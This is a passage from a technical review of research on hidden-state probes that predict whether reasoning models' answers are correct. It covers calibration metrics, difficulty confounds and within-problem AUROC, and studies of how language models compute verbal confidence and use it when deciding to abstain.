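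The training objective determines what p means. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best predictor under this kind of objective outputs the expected rate of correct answers given the activations. If 70% of the attempts with a certain activation pattern succeed, the best output for that pattern is 0.7. This doesn't require the model to have assessed its own answer. If the activations identified only the problem, the best output would be the model's success rate on that problem.

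Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the probe's predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a probe scores 100 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
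|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 8 (40%) | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 15 (50%) | 0.10 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 45 (90%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. AUROC measures how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. If all answers in a bin have the same score, the AUROC in this example is 0.77. Halving every score would raise the ECE to 0.335 but leave the AUROC at 0.77, because the ranking stays the same. A probe that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.68, the overall share correct, would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

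A low ECE can also hide large errors on part of the data. The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained on an 8-billion-parameter model was well calibrated overall. They then used repeated continuations to find incorrect traces in which a single step had made a correct answer practically unreachable. At the end of 81% of these traces, the probe still estimated the chance of a correct answer at 0.5 or more. Incorrect traces were a minority of the data, so errors on them had little effect on the overall ECE.

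### Probes at intermediate answers and first tokens

In early work, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models estimate the probability that their own answers were true. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, credit them with showing that models can predict their own correctness, but point out that the method requires generating extra text. Probes do not. One probe, which Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute to Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), is the mean activation on problems the model solves minus the mean on problems it fails, with both measured before the model starts to answer. Reflection directions are computed the same way. The probe worked well for factual questions but reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on grade-school mathematics.

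Reasoning models offer more places to probe, because they often write an answer several times before they stop. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces into chunks, starting a new chunk at each paragraph that contained a keyword such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract any answer in each chunk and check whether it was correct. They then merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring one and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token of each merged chunk. The probe could be a small two-layer network, but their search over probe sizes often selected a linear one.

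The probes were tested on six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic problems. Most AUROC values were above 0.7. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, although that test set had only 104 answers to 25 problems. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 and was above 0.10 in three of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

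Calibration transferred less well than ranking. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the MATH benchmark of competition problems had an AUROC of 0.76 on the harder AIME problems, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME. But its ECE was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe. A threshold such as "stop when confidence exceeds 0.9" can therefore give quite different accuracy on a new set of problems.

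On familiar problems, Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model at the first answer with a probe score above 0.85. This saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. They concluded that the model contains information about correctness that it doesn't use efficiently. If the probe's output is the model's confidence, the result fits poorly with the simple view that the model rechecks only when its confidence is low.

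Part of the apparent confidence signal could be information about upcoming reflection, because of how the traces were divided. Most chunks end just before the model writes something like "Wait", but the last chunk ends where the model stops reasoning. If last answers are correct more often than earlier ones, an activation that indicates only whether the model is about to stop would help predict correctness.

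The probe also worked before the answer appeared. On MATH problems, its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's answers on MATH were correct anyway. Problem difficulty would also produce an early signal, since the model has the whole problem from the start.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for signals of the outcome at the start of the trace. Qwen3-8B made one attempt at each of 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. At ten points between token 4 and token 512, David averaged the final-layer activations over the last four tokens and trained a linear probe on them. After only four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline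 that combined next-token entropy with the length of the text so far.

David interprets this as an early self-assessment by the model that simple uncertainty measures can't explain. But problem difficulty could explain much of it. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so 73% of its correct answers came from the easy half and 82% of its incorrect answers from the hard half. A score based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The proper baseline is therefore much closer to 0.84 than the entropy and length baseline of 0.59 is.

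David also reports results for each half separately. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Scoring the halves separately removes the difference in difficulty between them, but difficulty still varies within each half. Attempts also had a limit of 512 tokens, and 566 reached it, so some may have failed because they ran out of tokens. In that case, the probe was partly predicting whether a problem needs a long solution.

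### Difficulty in the activations

Activations contain plenty of information about problem difficulty. In Lugoloobi and Russell's study, the best probe's ranking of contest problems correlated with the human ranking at 0.88, and even a probe on a base model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.84. The human ratings came from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each problem's difficulty from which students solved it. For programming problems with human ratings, the best correlation was 0.81.

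On grade-school mathematics problems, the best correlation was only 0.58. The difficulty ratings for these problems came from the success rates of language models rather than people, and Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that models represent what people find hard better than what other models find hard. Their comparison can't establish this because the human-based and model-based ratings covered different sets of problems.

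They also used the difficulty probe's weights as a steering direction in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Steering towards "easy" shortened answers and improved accuracy on MATH-500 at every level of predicted difficulty. Steering towards "hard" lengthened answers and mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a meaningless word fragment until it reached the length limit, while the model steered towards "easy" wrote code and found the right answer.

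This shows that the direction has causal effects, but it provides little evidence about reflection. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a small mathematics model that wasn't trained to write long traces, and much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding runaway repetition. The experiment didn't measure confidence or backtracking. Lugoloobi and Russell warn that the effects may be specific to this model.

In a follow-up with Foster and Bankes, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed the mismatch between datasets by comparing human difficulty ratings with each model's own success rate on the same contest problems. They estimated success rates from 50 attempts per problem for the smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. Before the model had written anything, probes predicted human ratings with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 and the model's own success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Some of this gap probably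 reflects noise in the success rates, since five attempts per problem give GPT-OSS-20B only six possible values.

Much of the information about how difficult people find a problem is in its text. A linear model based on word frequencies correlated with human difficulty ratings at 0.72 to 0.74. The activations add something beyond this, but a probe could rank problems fairly well without detecting the language model's own estimate of difficulty.

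A linear probe that predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success before the attempt did worse when the model reasoned for longer. From low to high reasoning effort, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, using a majority vote over five attempts, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A non-linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information had apparently become harder for a linear probe to extract.

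Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the model wrote longer traces for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. This complicates the common-cause account, on which difficulty produces both uncertainty and reflection. A model may recognise features typical of problems that people find hard and write a long, careful trace even when it is unlikely to fail. A direction that tracks this kind of difficulty could therefore predict the amount of reflection well but uncertainty poorly.

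Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, measure difficulty by how many reasoning tokens remain, so it changes during the trace. They trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of this number from the activation at the end of each step, and used the prediction to decide how strongly to suppress reflection keywords. On MATH-500, this shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's traces by 18.7% while accuracy stayed at 92.0%. Their measure is closer to progress through the trace than to the difficulty of the problem. Using it as evidence about reflection is also partly circular, because the remaining tokens include any reflections the model has yet to write.

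### Separating the problem from the attempt

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that the usual way of evaluating correctness probes, with AUROC, can't show whether they contain information about the attempt. AUROC compares every correct attempt with every incorrect one and gives a point when the correct attempt has the higher score, or half a point for a tie. Some of these pairs are attempts at the same problem, and the rest are attempts at different problems.

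Let N_same and N_diff be the number of pairs of each kind, and let A_within and A_between be the average points per pair. The total is then N_same × A_within + N_diff × A_between. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

AUROC_pooled = λ · A_within + (1 − λ) · A_between, where λ = N_same / (N_same + N_diff)

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at that problem, so all same-problem pairs are ties and count as half a point each. A_within is therefore exactly 0.5, however well the score distinguishes easy problems from hard ones.

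Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten attempts at each. The model gets nine attempts right on the first question and one right on the second. A score of 1 for every attempt at the first question and 0 for every attempt at the second has a pooled AUROC of 0.9, although it is useless for choosing between two attempts at the same question. AUROC compares each correct attempt with each incorrect one, which gives 100 pairs here. The 18 pairs from the same question are ties and earn half a point each. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, earning one point for each, and fails only by ranking the one failure on the first question above the one success on the second. The total is 90 points out of 100.

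In larger datasets, λ is usually tiny. With 100 problems and ten attempts at each, half of them correct, only 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs come from the same problem, so λ is 0.01. A score that ranked all 2,500 correctly but did no better than chance across problems would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.505. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, λ is zero and the AUROC contains no comparisons within a problem.

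Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had already drawn this distinction in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, where they defined a measure of how often the more confident of two answers to the same question is the correct one. They needed it because their method weights several answers to one question by confidence, and a score that is the same for every answer would have no effect. Bulut applied the same idea to claims that probes can detect from a model's internal state whether an attempt will succeed.

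Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using 192,315 public answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. The predictor for each answer was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This predictor uses neither the trace nor the text of the problem, but it reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes of internal states. On graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached 0.917.

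This shows only that difficulty could explain such results. The predictor has access to the outcomes of other attempts, which a probe doesn't have, and a probe with the same AUROC might use different information. Bulut therefore also tested a probe directly.

### Testing a probe within problems

For this test, Bulut used a public dataset in which a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Bulut ran the saved text through a compressed copy of the model to get the activations. A probe built like David's, using the first four tokens, had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, almost the same as David's 0.84.

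Bulut then evaluated the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The average AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It was statistically indistinguishable from 0.5 at all ten points up to token 512. Those 22 problems accounted for 94% of all failures in the collection, so the result doesn't come from leaving out most of the failures.

The reconstruction reproduces only part of what David found. Bulut's pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and to about 0.55 from token 32, whereas David's stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first 100 tokens. The models were different, and David's 512-token limit may have made failures easier to predict. Bulut's result is strong evidence that a probe can reach a high pooled AUROC at the fourth token without information about the attempt, but it doesn't explain David's results at later tokens.

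A probe trained on many problems at once might overlook a weaker signal within each one. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its average within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Probes trained separately on each problem found most of the signal in three problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. These three contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the incorrect attempts were four to six times shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that the model sometimes answered without reasoning and that the probes could detect this from the first few tokens.

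Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two small models. The baseline predicted success from the model's identity and the problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text features. A second version added 15 measures from the first 512 tokens, such as average entropy and changes in the activations. On the 17 held-out problems, the added measures raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so there was no clear benefit, but a fairly large one remains possible. The test also used summary measures rather than the full activations, which makes it weaker evidence against probes than the within-problem test.

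*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clearer signal within problems. The study used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times, and a synthetic task that asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Kirin's probe used the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Among 73 held-out pairs of attempts at the same question, it gave the correct one a higher score 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The probe's pooled result could reflect difficulty, since its AUROC on one set of 1,164 questions was 0.683, compared with 0.681 for token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question.

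The probe seems to respond mostly to how early an attempt states its answer. It may be detecting a tendency to answer too soon rather than doubt about the answer, as in two of Bulut's three exceptional problems. In 78% of the pairs, the incorrect attempt stated its answer earlier than the correct one. The probe picked out the correct attempt in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. On grade-school mathematics and in a second version of the model, Kirin's within-problem results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

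Measures based on output probabilities show a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues tested four of them on five models and three benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. One of the best was the difference in log-probability between the most likely and the twentieth most likely next token, averaged over the whole response. It correctly ranked 80.1% of response pairs from different questions but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Negative average token entropy had an average within-question AUROC of 0.532. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.499, so entropy is of almost no use for telling that model's correct answers to a question from its incorrect ones.

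The table compares results for all pairs pooled with results for pairs from the same problem. The last three rows come from Kirin.

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Same-problem pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut's probe after 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Log-probability gap over the whole response (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Probe after 48 tokens, logic task | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| Probe after 32 tokens, logic task, second model version | 0.653 | 0.57 |
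| Probe after 96 tokens, grade-school mathematics | 0.632 | 0.53 |

Early probes do poorly within problems partly because the information that distinguishes attempts at the same question is stronger near the end of an attempt. Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 tokens contained most of the information for ranking questions by difficulty, but short openings were close to chance at distinguishing attempts at the same question. Averaging the log-probability gap over only the final answer raised the overall within-question AUROC to 0.633.

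Probes at intermediate answers, like those of Zhang and colleagues, use activations from the part of the trace where information about the attempt should be strongest. They also have an advantage over David's design because one trace can contain both correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. Bulut didn't test these probes, but predicts that using a question-only baseline and evaluating within problems would substantially reduce their apparent performance. Comparing answers within one trace would hold difficulty constant, but later answers may be correct more often because the model has done more work, so a fair test would also have to control for each answer's position in the trace.

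### Reflection directions that predict correctness

The same criticism applies to reflection directions. A direction extracted from many problems can partly encode problem difficulty, so projections onto it may predict which problems a model fails even if they are unrelated to whether a particular attempt succeeds. The main evidence that the reflection direction encodes uncertainty is the correctness classifier in *ReflCtrl*, which could perform well for this reason.

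Correctness can also be predicted from the written trace alone, without access to the model's internal state. Subhnil and colleagues compared their activation probe with a classifier that used 11 features of the trace, including how often the model verified its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared and how long the sentences were. The text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one, while the probe reached 0.81 for both. A direction that tracked only how much the model had been reflecting could therefore predict correctness reasonably well without representing uncertainty.

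A better test would be to calculate the AUROC of the reflection projection separately for each problem, over many attempts. A value near 0.5 would mean that the projection's success across problems came from differences between problems. A higher value would rule out difficulty as the whole explanation, but the results from Bulut and Kirin suggest then checking whether the incorrect attempts were shorter or reached an answer sooner.

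A value near 0.5 wouldn't rule out one form of uncertainty. A model might start every attempt at a type of problem it often gets wrong with the same low confidence. That confidence could be well calibrated and could cause the model to reflect more, but it wouldn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, so comparing correct and incorrect attempts can't detect this cause. Detecting it would require changing the model's confidence while keeping the problem the same.

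## How models represent and use confidence

To change a model's confidence while keeping the problem the same, researchers need to know where the model represents confidence, if it does. When a model's output states 90% confidence, the model might only be translating its token probabilities into words. It might instead be reporting a separate judgement of its answer. That judgement would be an internal variable that could trigger reflection, and researchers could compare it with a reflection direction. The most detailed evidence comes from short factual questions, which models mostly answered without reasoning first.

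### When the model computes verbal confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of how a model arrives at a confidence rating. On the just-in-time account, the model works out a rating from the question and answer only when prompted for one. On the cached account, the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

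The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt gave the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a request to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model had to give its rating immediately.

A transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations at the newline after the answer therefore can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If changing them predictably raises or lowers the rating, the model must have evaluated something by that point.

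Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model with a direction computed from the 25 most confident and 25 least confident trials. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The answers were only a few tokens long, and a check with GPT-4o-mini found no hedging words such as "maybe" in them. The model stated higher confidence when the direction was added at the newline and lower confidence when it was subtracted.

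They then used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Replacing the answer's input vectors with averages from other questions reduced the stated confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the newline in a single layer then recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence. They also used mean ablation, leaving the answer intact but replacing the newline activation with an average over confident and unconfident trials. This partly disrupted the ratings.

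These results could also arise if the newline stored the content of the answer and the model derived its rating from that. To test this, the researchers swapped newline activations between questions, leaving the question and answer in each prompt unchanged. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which measured how much disruption any activation from another question causes.

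The table compares the newline with the final colon, where the model produces its rating, and with the token right after the newline, which served as a control.

| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24% of confidence recovered at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery in late layers | No recovery |
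| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap | Rating moves towards the donor's, peak at layer 26 | Same pattern in later layers | No effect |

The effects appear several layers earlier at the newline than at the colon, as the cached account predicts. The near-complete recovery at the colon is less informative, because the model converts the activation there directly into the rating.

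Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token position reads from earlier ones. They used a shorter prompt, which the model answered with a digit from 0 to 9. When they blocked the colon from reading the question and answer, the digit changed in about 10% of trials, no more than when they blocked it from reading the control token. When they blocked the colon from reading the newline, the digit changed in about 21% of trials, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from reading the answer had a similar effect at layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

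This is good evidence that the model stores an evaluation at the newline, but not that the rating comes mainly from there. In the longer prompt, stopping the colon from reading the newline had no effect, probably because information can also travel through the more than 100 tokens between them. Stopping all later tokens from reading the answer changed the rating in 70% of trials, and letting only the newline read it reduced this to 40%. Other tokens must therefore also contribute, including some after the request that could evaluate the answer at that point. Kumaran and colleagues describe caching as the dominant pathway, which is a slightly stronger claim than these figures support.

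The prompt also began by telling the model that it would see a question and its earlier answer, which may hint that some judgement of the answer will follow. The experiments show that the model evaluates an answer before it is explicitly asked to, but they leave some doubt about whether it does so in ordinary writing.

### Confidence beyond token probabilities

To find out whether the stored evaluation was just a summary of token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict verbal confidence from both. They recorded the log-probability of each token in the answer and computed six measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence. They then added the newline activations to the same regression and calculated the improvement:

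R²_unique = R²_both − R²_probabilities

The improvement was largest at layer 40, where it was 0.38, so the activations explained a further 38% of the variance that the six measures didn't.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but the regression doesn't show what the extra information is. Activations also contain the topic of the question and the type of answer, which could explain some of the difference if the model gives high ratings to whole categories of question. The six measures cover only the answer the model gave, and don't include how probability was spread over other possible answers, as semantic entropy would. Layer 40 also comes well after the layers where changing the newline had the most effect on the rating, so the model may not use all the information the regression found there.

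The interventions provide better evidence that verbal confidence is separate from the process that selects the answer. The activation at the last token before the answer directly determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation at that position did not change the stated confidence, but the same interventions at the newline did.

Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, was the only reasoning model among the three in the study. It reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens about each trivia question before answering, then rated its answer. Again, patching the newline restored much of the lost confidence, and swaps shifted ratings towards those of the donor question, mainly upwards. Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left little room for confident ratings to rise.

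Mean ablation at the newline, however, had no more effect than at the control position. This may be because the model can also get its confidence from the trace, so removing the copy at the newline makes little difference. Probes predicted the eventual rating increasingly well through the trace, and about as well at its last token as at the newline.

The information in the trace is more interesting for research on reflection, because any reconsidering happens there. But the probes predicted the rating Magistral gave at the end, so a signal halfway through the trace could reflect how easy the question was rather than the model's confidence at that point. Trivia questions also require little of the trial and error that leads to backtracking in mathematics.

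### Using confidence to decide whether to answer

A model could represent confidence without acting on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence influences a model's decision to abstain (decline to answer). They used four models, none prompted to reason, and 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

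In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers' main measure of confidence was the probability of the chosen option, adjusted for calibration. They also asked separately for a verbal rating. In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

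They predicted abstention in the second phase from confidence in the first:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

Here σ is the same function that converts a probe's output to a probability, and difficulty is GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options in different orders. With confidence as the only predictor, β_C was −4.87 for GPT-4o. The curve's slope near its midpoint is about a quarter of this coefficient, so a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowers the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The midpoint, where GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, was at a confidence of about 77%.

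Once the regression included confidence, difficulty added little (p = 0.053). The classifier in *ReflCtrl* lacked this kind of control. If difficulty caused both low confidence and abstention, with no link between them, confidence should have lost most of its predictive power when difficulty was added. But confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over predicting the average abstention rate, so it left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained.

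The third phase used steering, which requires access to activations, so it covered only Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, where it answered more questions it was unsure about.

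In a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible intermediate steps, a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the four answers accounted for 67.1% of the steering effect. A change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence accounted for another 26.2%. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence and, to a lesser extent, by changing the rule for acting on it.

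This conclusion is weaker than it looks because of how confidence was measured. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The first intermediate step in the analysis is the change in the gap between these same probabilities, which is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain. The steering direction has a related problem. It came from contrasting questions where this gap was large with questions where it was small, so it may partly represent a preference for the fifth option, just as a behaviour direction mixes a behaviour with whatever accompanies it.

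A later experiment avoided this problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, extracted two directions from Gemma 4 31B before the prompt had mentioned abstention. One separated high from low verbal confidence, and the other high from low answer probability. Kumaran removed their shared component and steered with what remained of each. Both changed how often the model abstained, although steering verbal confidence upwards had a small effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. This is better evidence that at least two separate confidence signals influence the decision to abstain.

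In the fourth phase of the earlier study, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the confidence from the first phase strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions. Leaving out difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was approximately

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of 46%, whereas a model following the instruction exactly would switch at 80%. GPT-4o was therefore much more cautious than the prompt asked. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold, and they used the most effective one. A model can use confidence in a decision and still depend heavily on how the prompt describes that decision.

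### From abstaining to backtracking

When a model abstains or backtracks, it chooses whether to stand by an answer, and it could make either choice by comparing its confidence with a threshold. The abstention experiments suggest that a separate representation of confidence can affect what a model does next, which makes the upstream-cause account more plausible. Like those experiments, a good test of backtracking would measure confidence before the choice, control for difficulty and intervene on confidence.

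Abstention in these experiments is only partly comparable to backtracking. The model chose once, at a fixed position, between options listed in the prompt, whereas a reasoning model can backtrack at any of hundreds of steps without being told to consider it. Low confidence also ends the work when a model abstains but prolongs it when a model backtracks. Kumaran and colleagues list backtracking and verification among the decisions that confidence might control but that they didn't test.

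### Components that set expressed confidence

Some parts of a model change how confident its output looks without evaluating the answer. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues described one example, which they called entropy neurons. These neurons are in the last layer's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. As Kumaran and colleagues summarize the work, the neurons write to directions in the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens.

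Entropy neurons act indirectly through LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its token scores. When an entropy neuron makes the residual stream larger, LayerNorm shrinks everything in it, including the parts that determine the scores. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises token entropy from 0.37 to 0.58, but the same token remains the most likely.

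*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed this in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Removing the three strongest of these neurons changed entropy much more than it changed prediction quality. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes after it is trained to follow instructions. It found largely the same neurons, with similar properties, before and after that training, so they can't explain the change.

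Entropy neurons are another reason to treat token entropy as a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. A direction found by minimising entropy, such as Zhang and colleagues' confidence vector, could partly reflect these neurons.

Other components raise the confidence that a model states. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two 3-billion-parameter models that answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers with high ratings and replaced each with the correct answer. In the cases where this made the model much less likely to give a high rating, they estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

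Much of the effect came from a small circuit of about 3,000 connections out of more than 500,000. Keeping only these connections preserved at least 70% of the effect, while removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and most were the same across different sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues found that the circuit responded to the presence of a committed answer, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

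Steering the ten most important components reduced expected calibration error on trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. Both models had been badly overconfident, so lowering all their ratings could have produced much of this improvement without making them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the circuit as one part of a larger confidence system. That is compatible with caching, since a model could retrieve a stored evaluation at the newline and then inflate it when producing the rating. A direction that separates high from low stated confidence would pick up both the stored evaluation and the inflation.

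### Stated confidence and the chance of being right

A model's stated confidence can also be quite separate from its internal information about its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters either to solve a problem or to rate their confidence without solving it. For Qwen2.5-7B, they trained one probe to predict how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. Both worked fairly well on new problems, explaining 55% and 85% of the variance respectively, but the cosine similarity between the two probe directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

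Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. The success rate over 50 attempts is a property of the problem, so this information may be closer to difficulty than to confidence in a particular answer. A low cosine between probes doesn't mean that two variables are unrelated, because training can produce weights that cancel out other properties in the activations. When they used differences in means instead, the cosine reached +0.26.

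That figure comes from prompts for a rating alone. With prompts for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so states associated with high stated confidence looked more like those associated with failure. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt put the rating before the solution, and they say they took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore can't come from reasoning the model had already written, though it might come from preparing to solve the problem. For reflection research, it may matter more that the cosine between two directions can change sign when the instructions change.

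Kumaran offers an explanation of what verbal confidence measures if it doesn't mainly measure accuracy. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or abstain. For each set of ratings, Kumaran compared how well they predicted the decision with how well they predicted correctness:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

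Four of the models were reasoning models, and their traces were included when they gave ratings and made decisions. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of these models and datasets, meaning that verbal confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median gap across all 16 was 0.16.

A positive gap could arise even if verbal confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model decided by comparing that estimate with a threshold. For models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This test is harder to interpret in reasoning models, because the probability of the final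 answer token captures little of the uncertainty in a long trace.

The activations of Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. Immediately after the answer, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. On the last token of the question, the decision probe reached 0.68, so most of the signal appeared after the model had seen the options and chosen an answer. This suggests that the evaluation Kumaran and colleagues found at the newline in Gemma 3 may be partly a readiness to commit to the answer and only partly an estimate of whether the answer is right.

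If reasoning models have a similar state after each intermediate answer, it could help determine whether they stop or write "Wait". It would also make uncertainty harder to separate from behaviour, because being ready to commit to an answer is already close to tending not to reconsider it. None of these experiments tested for such a state in the middle of a trace.

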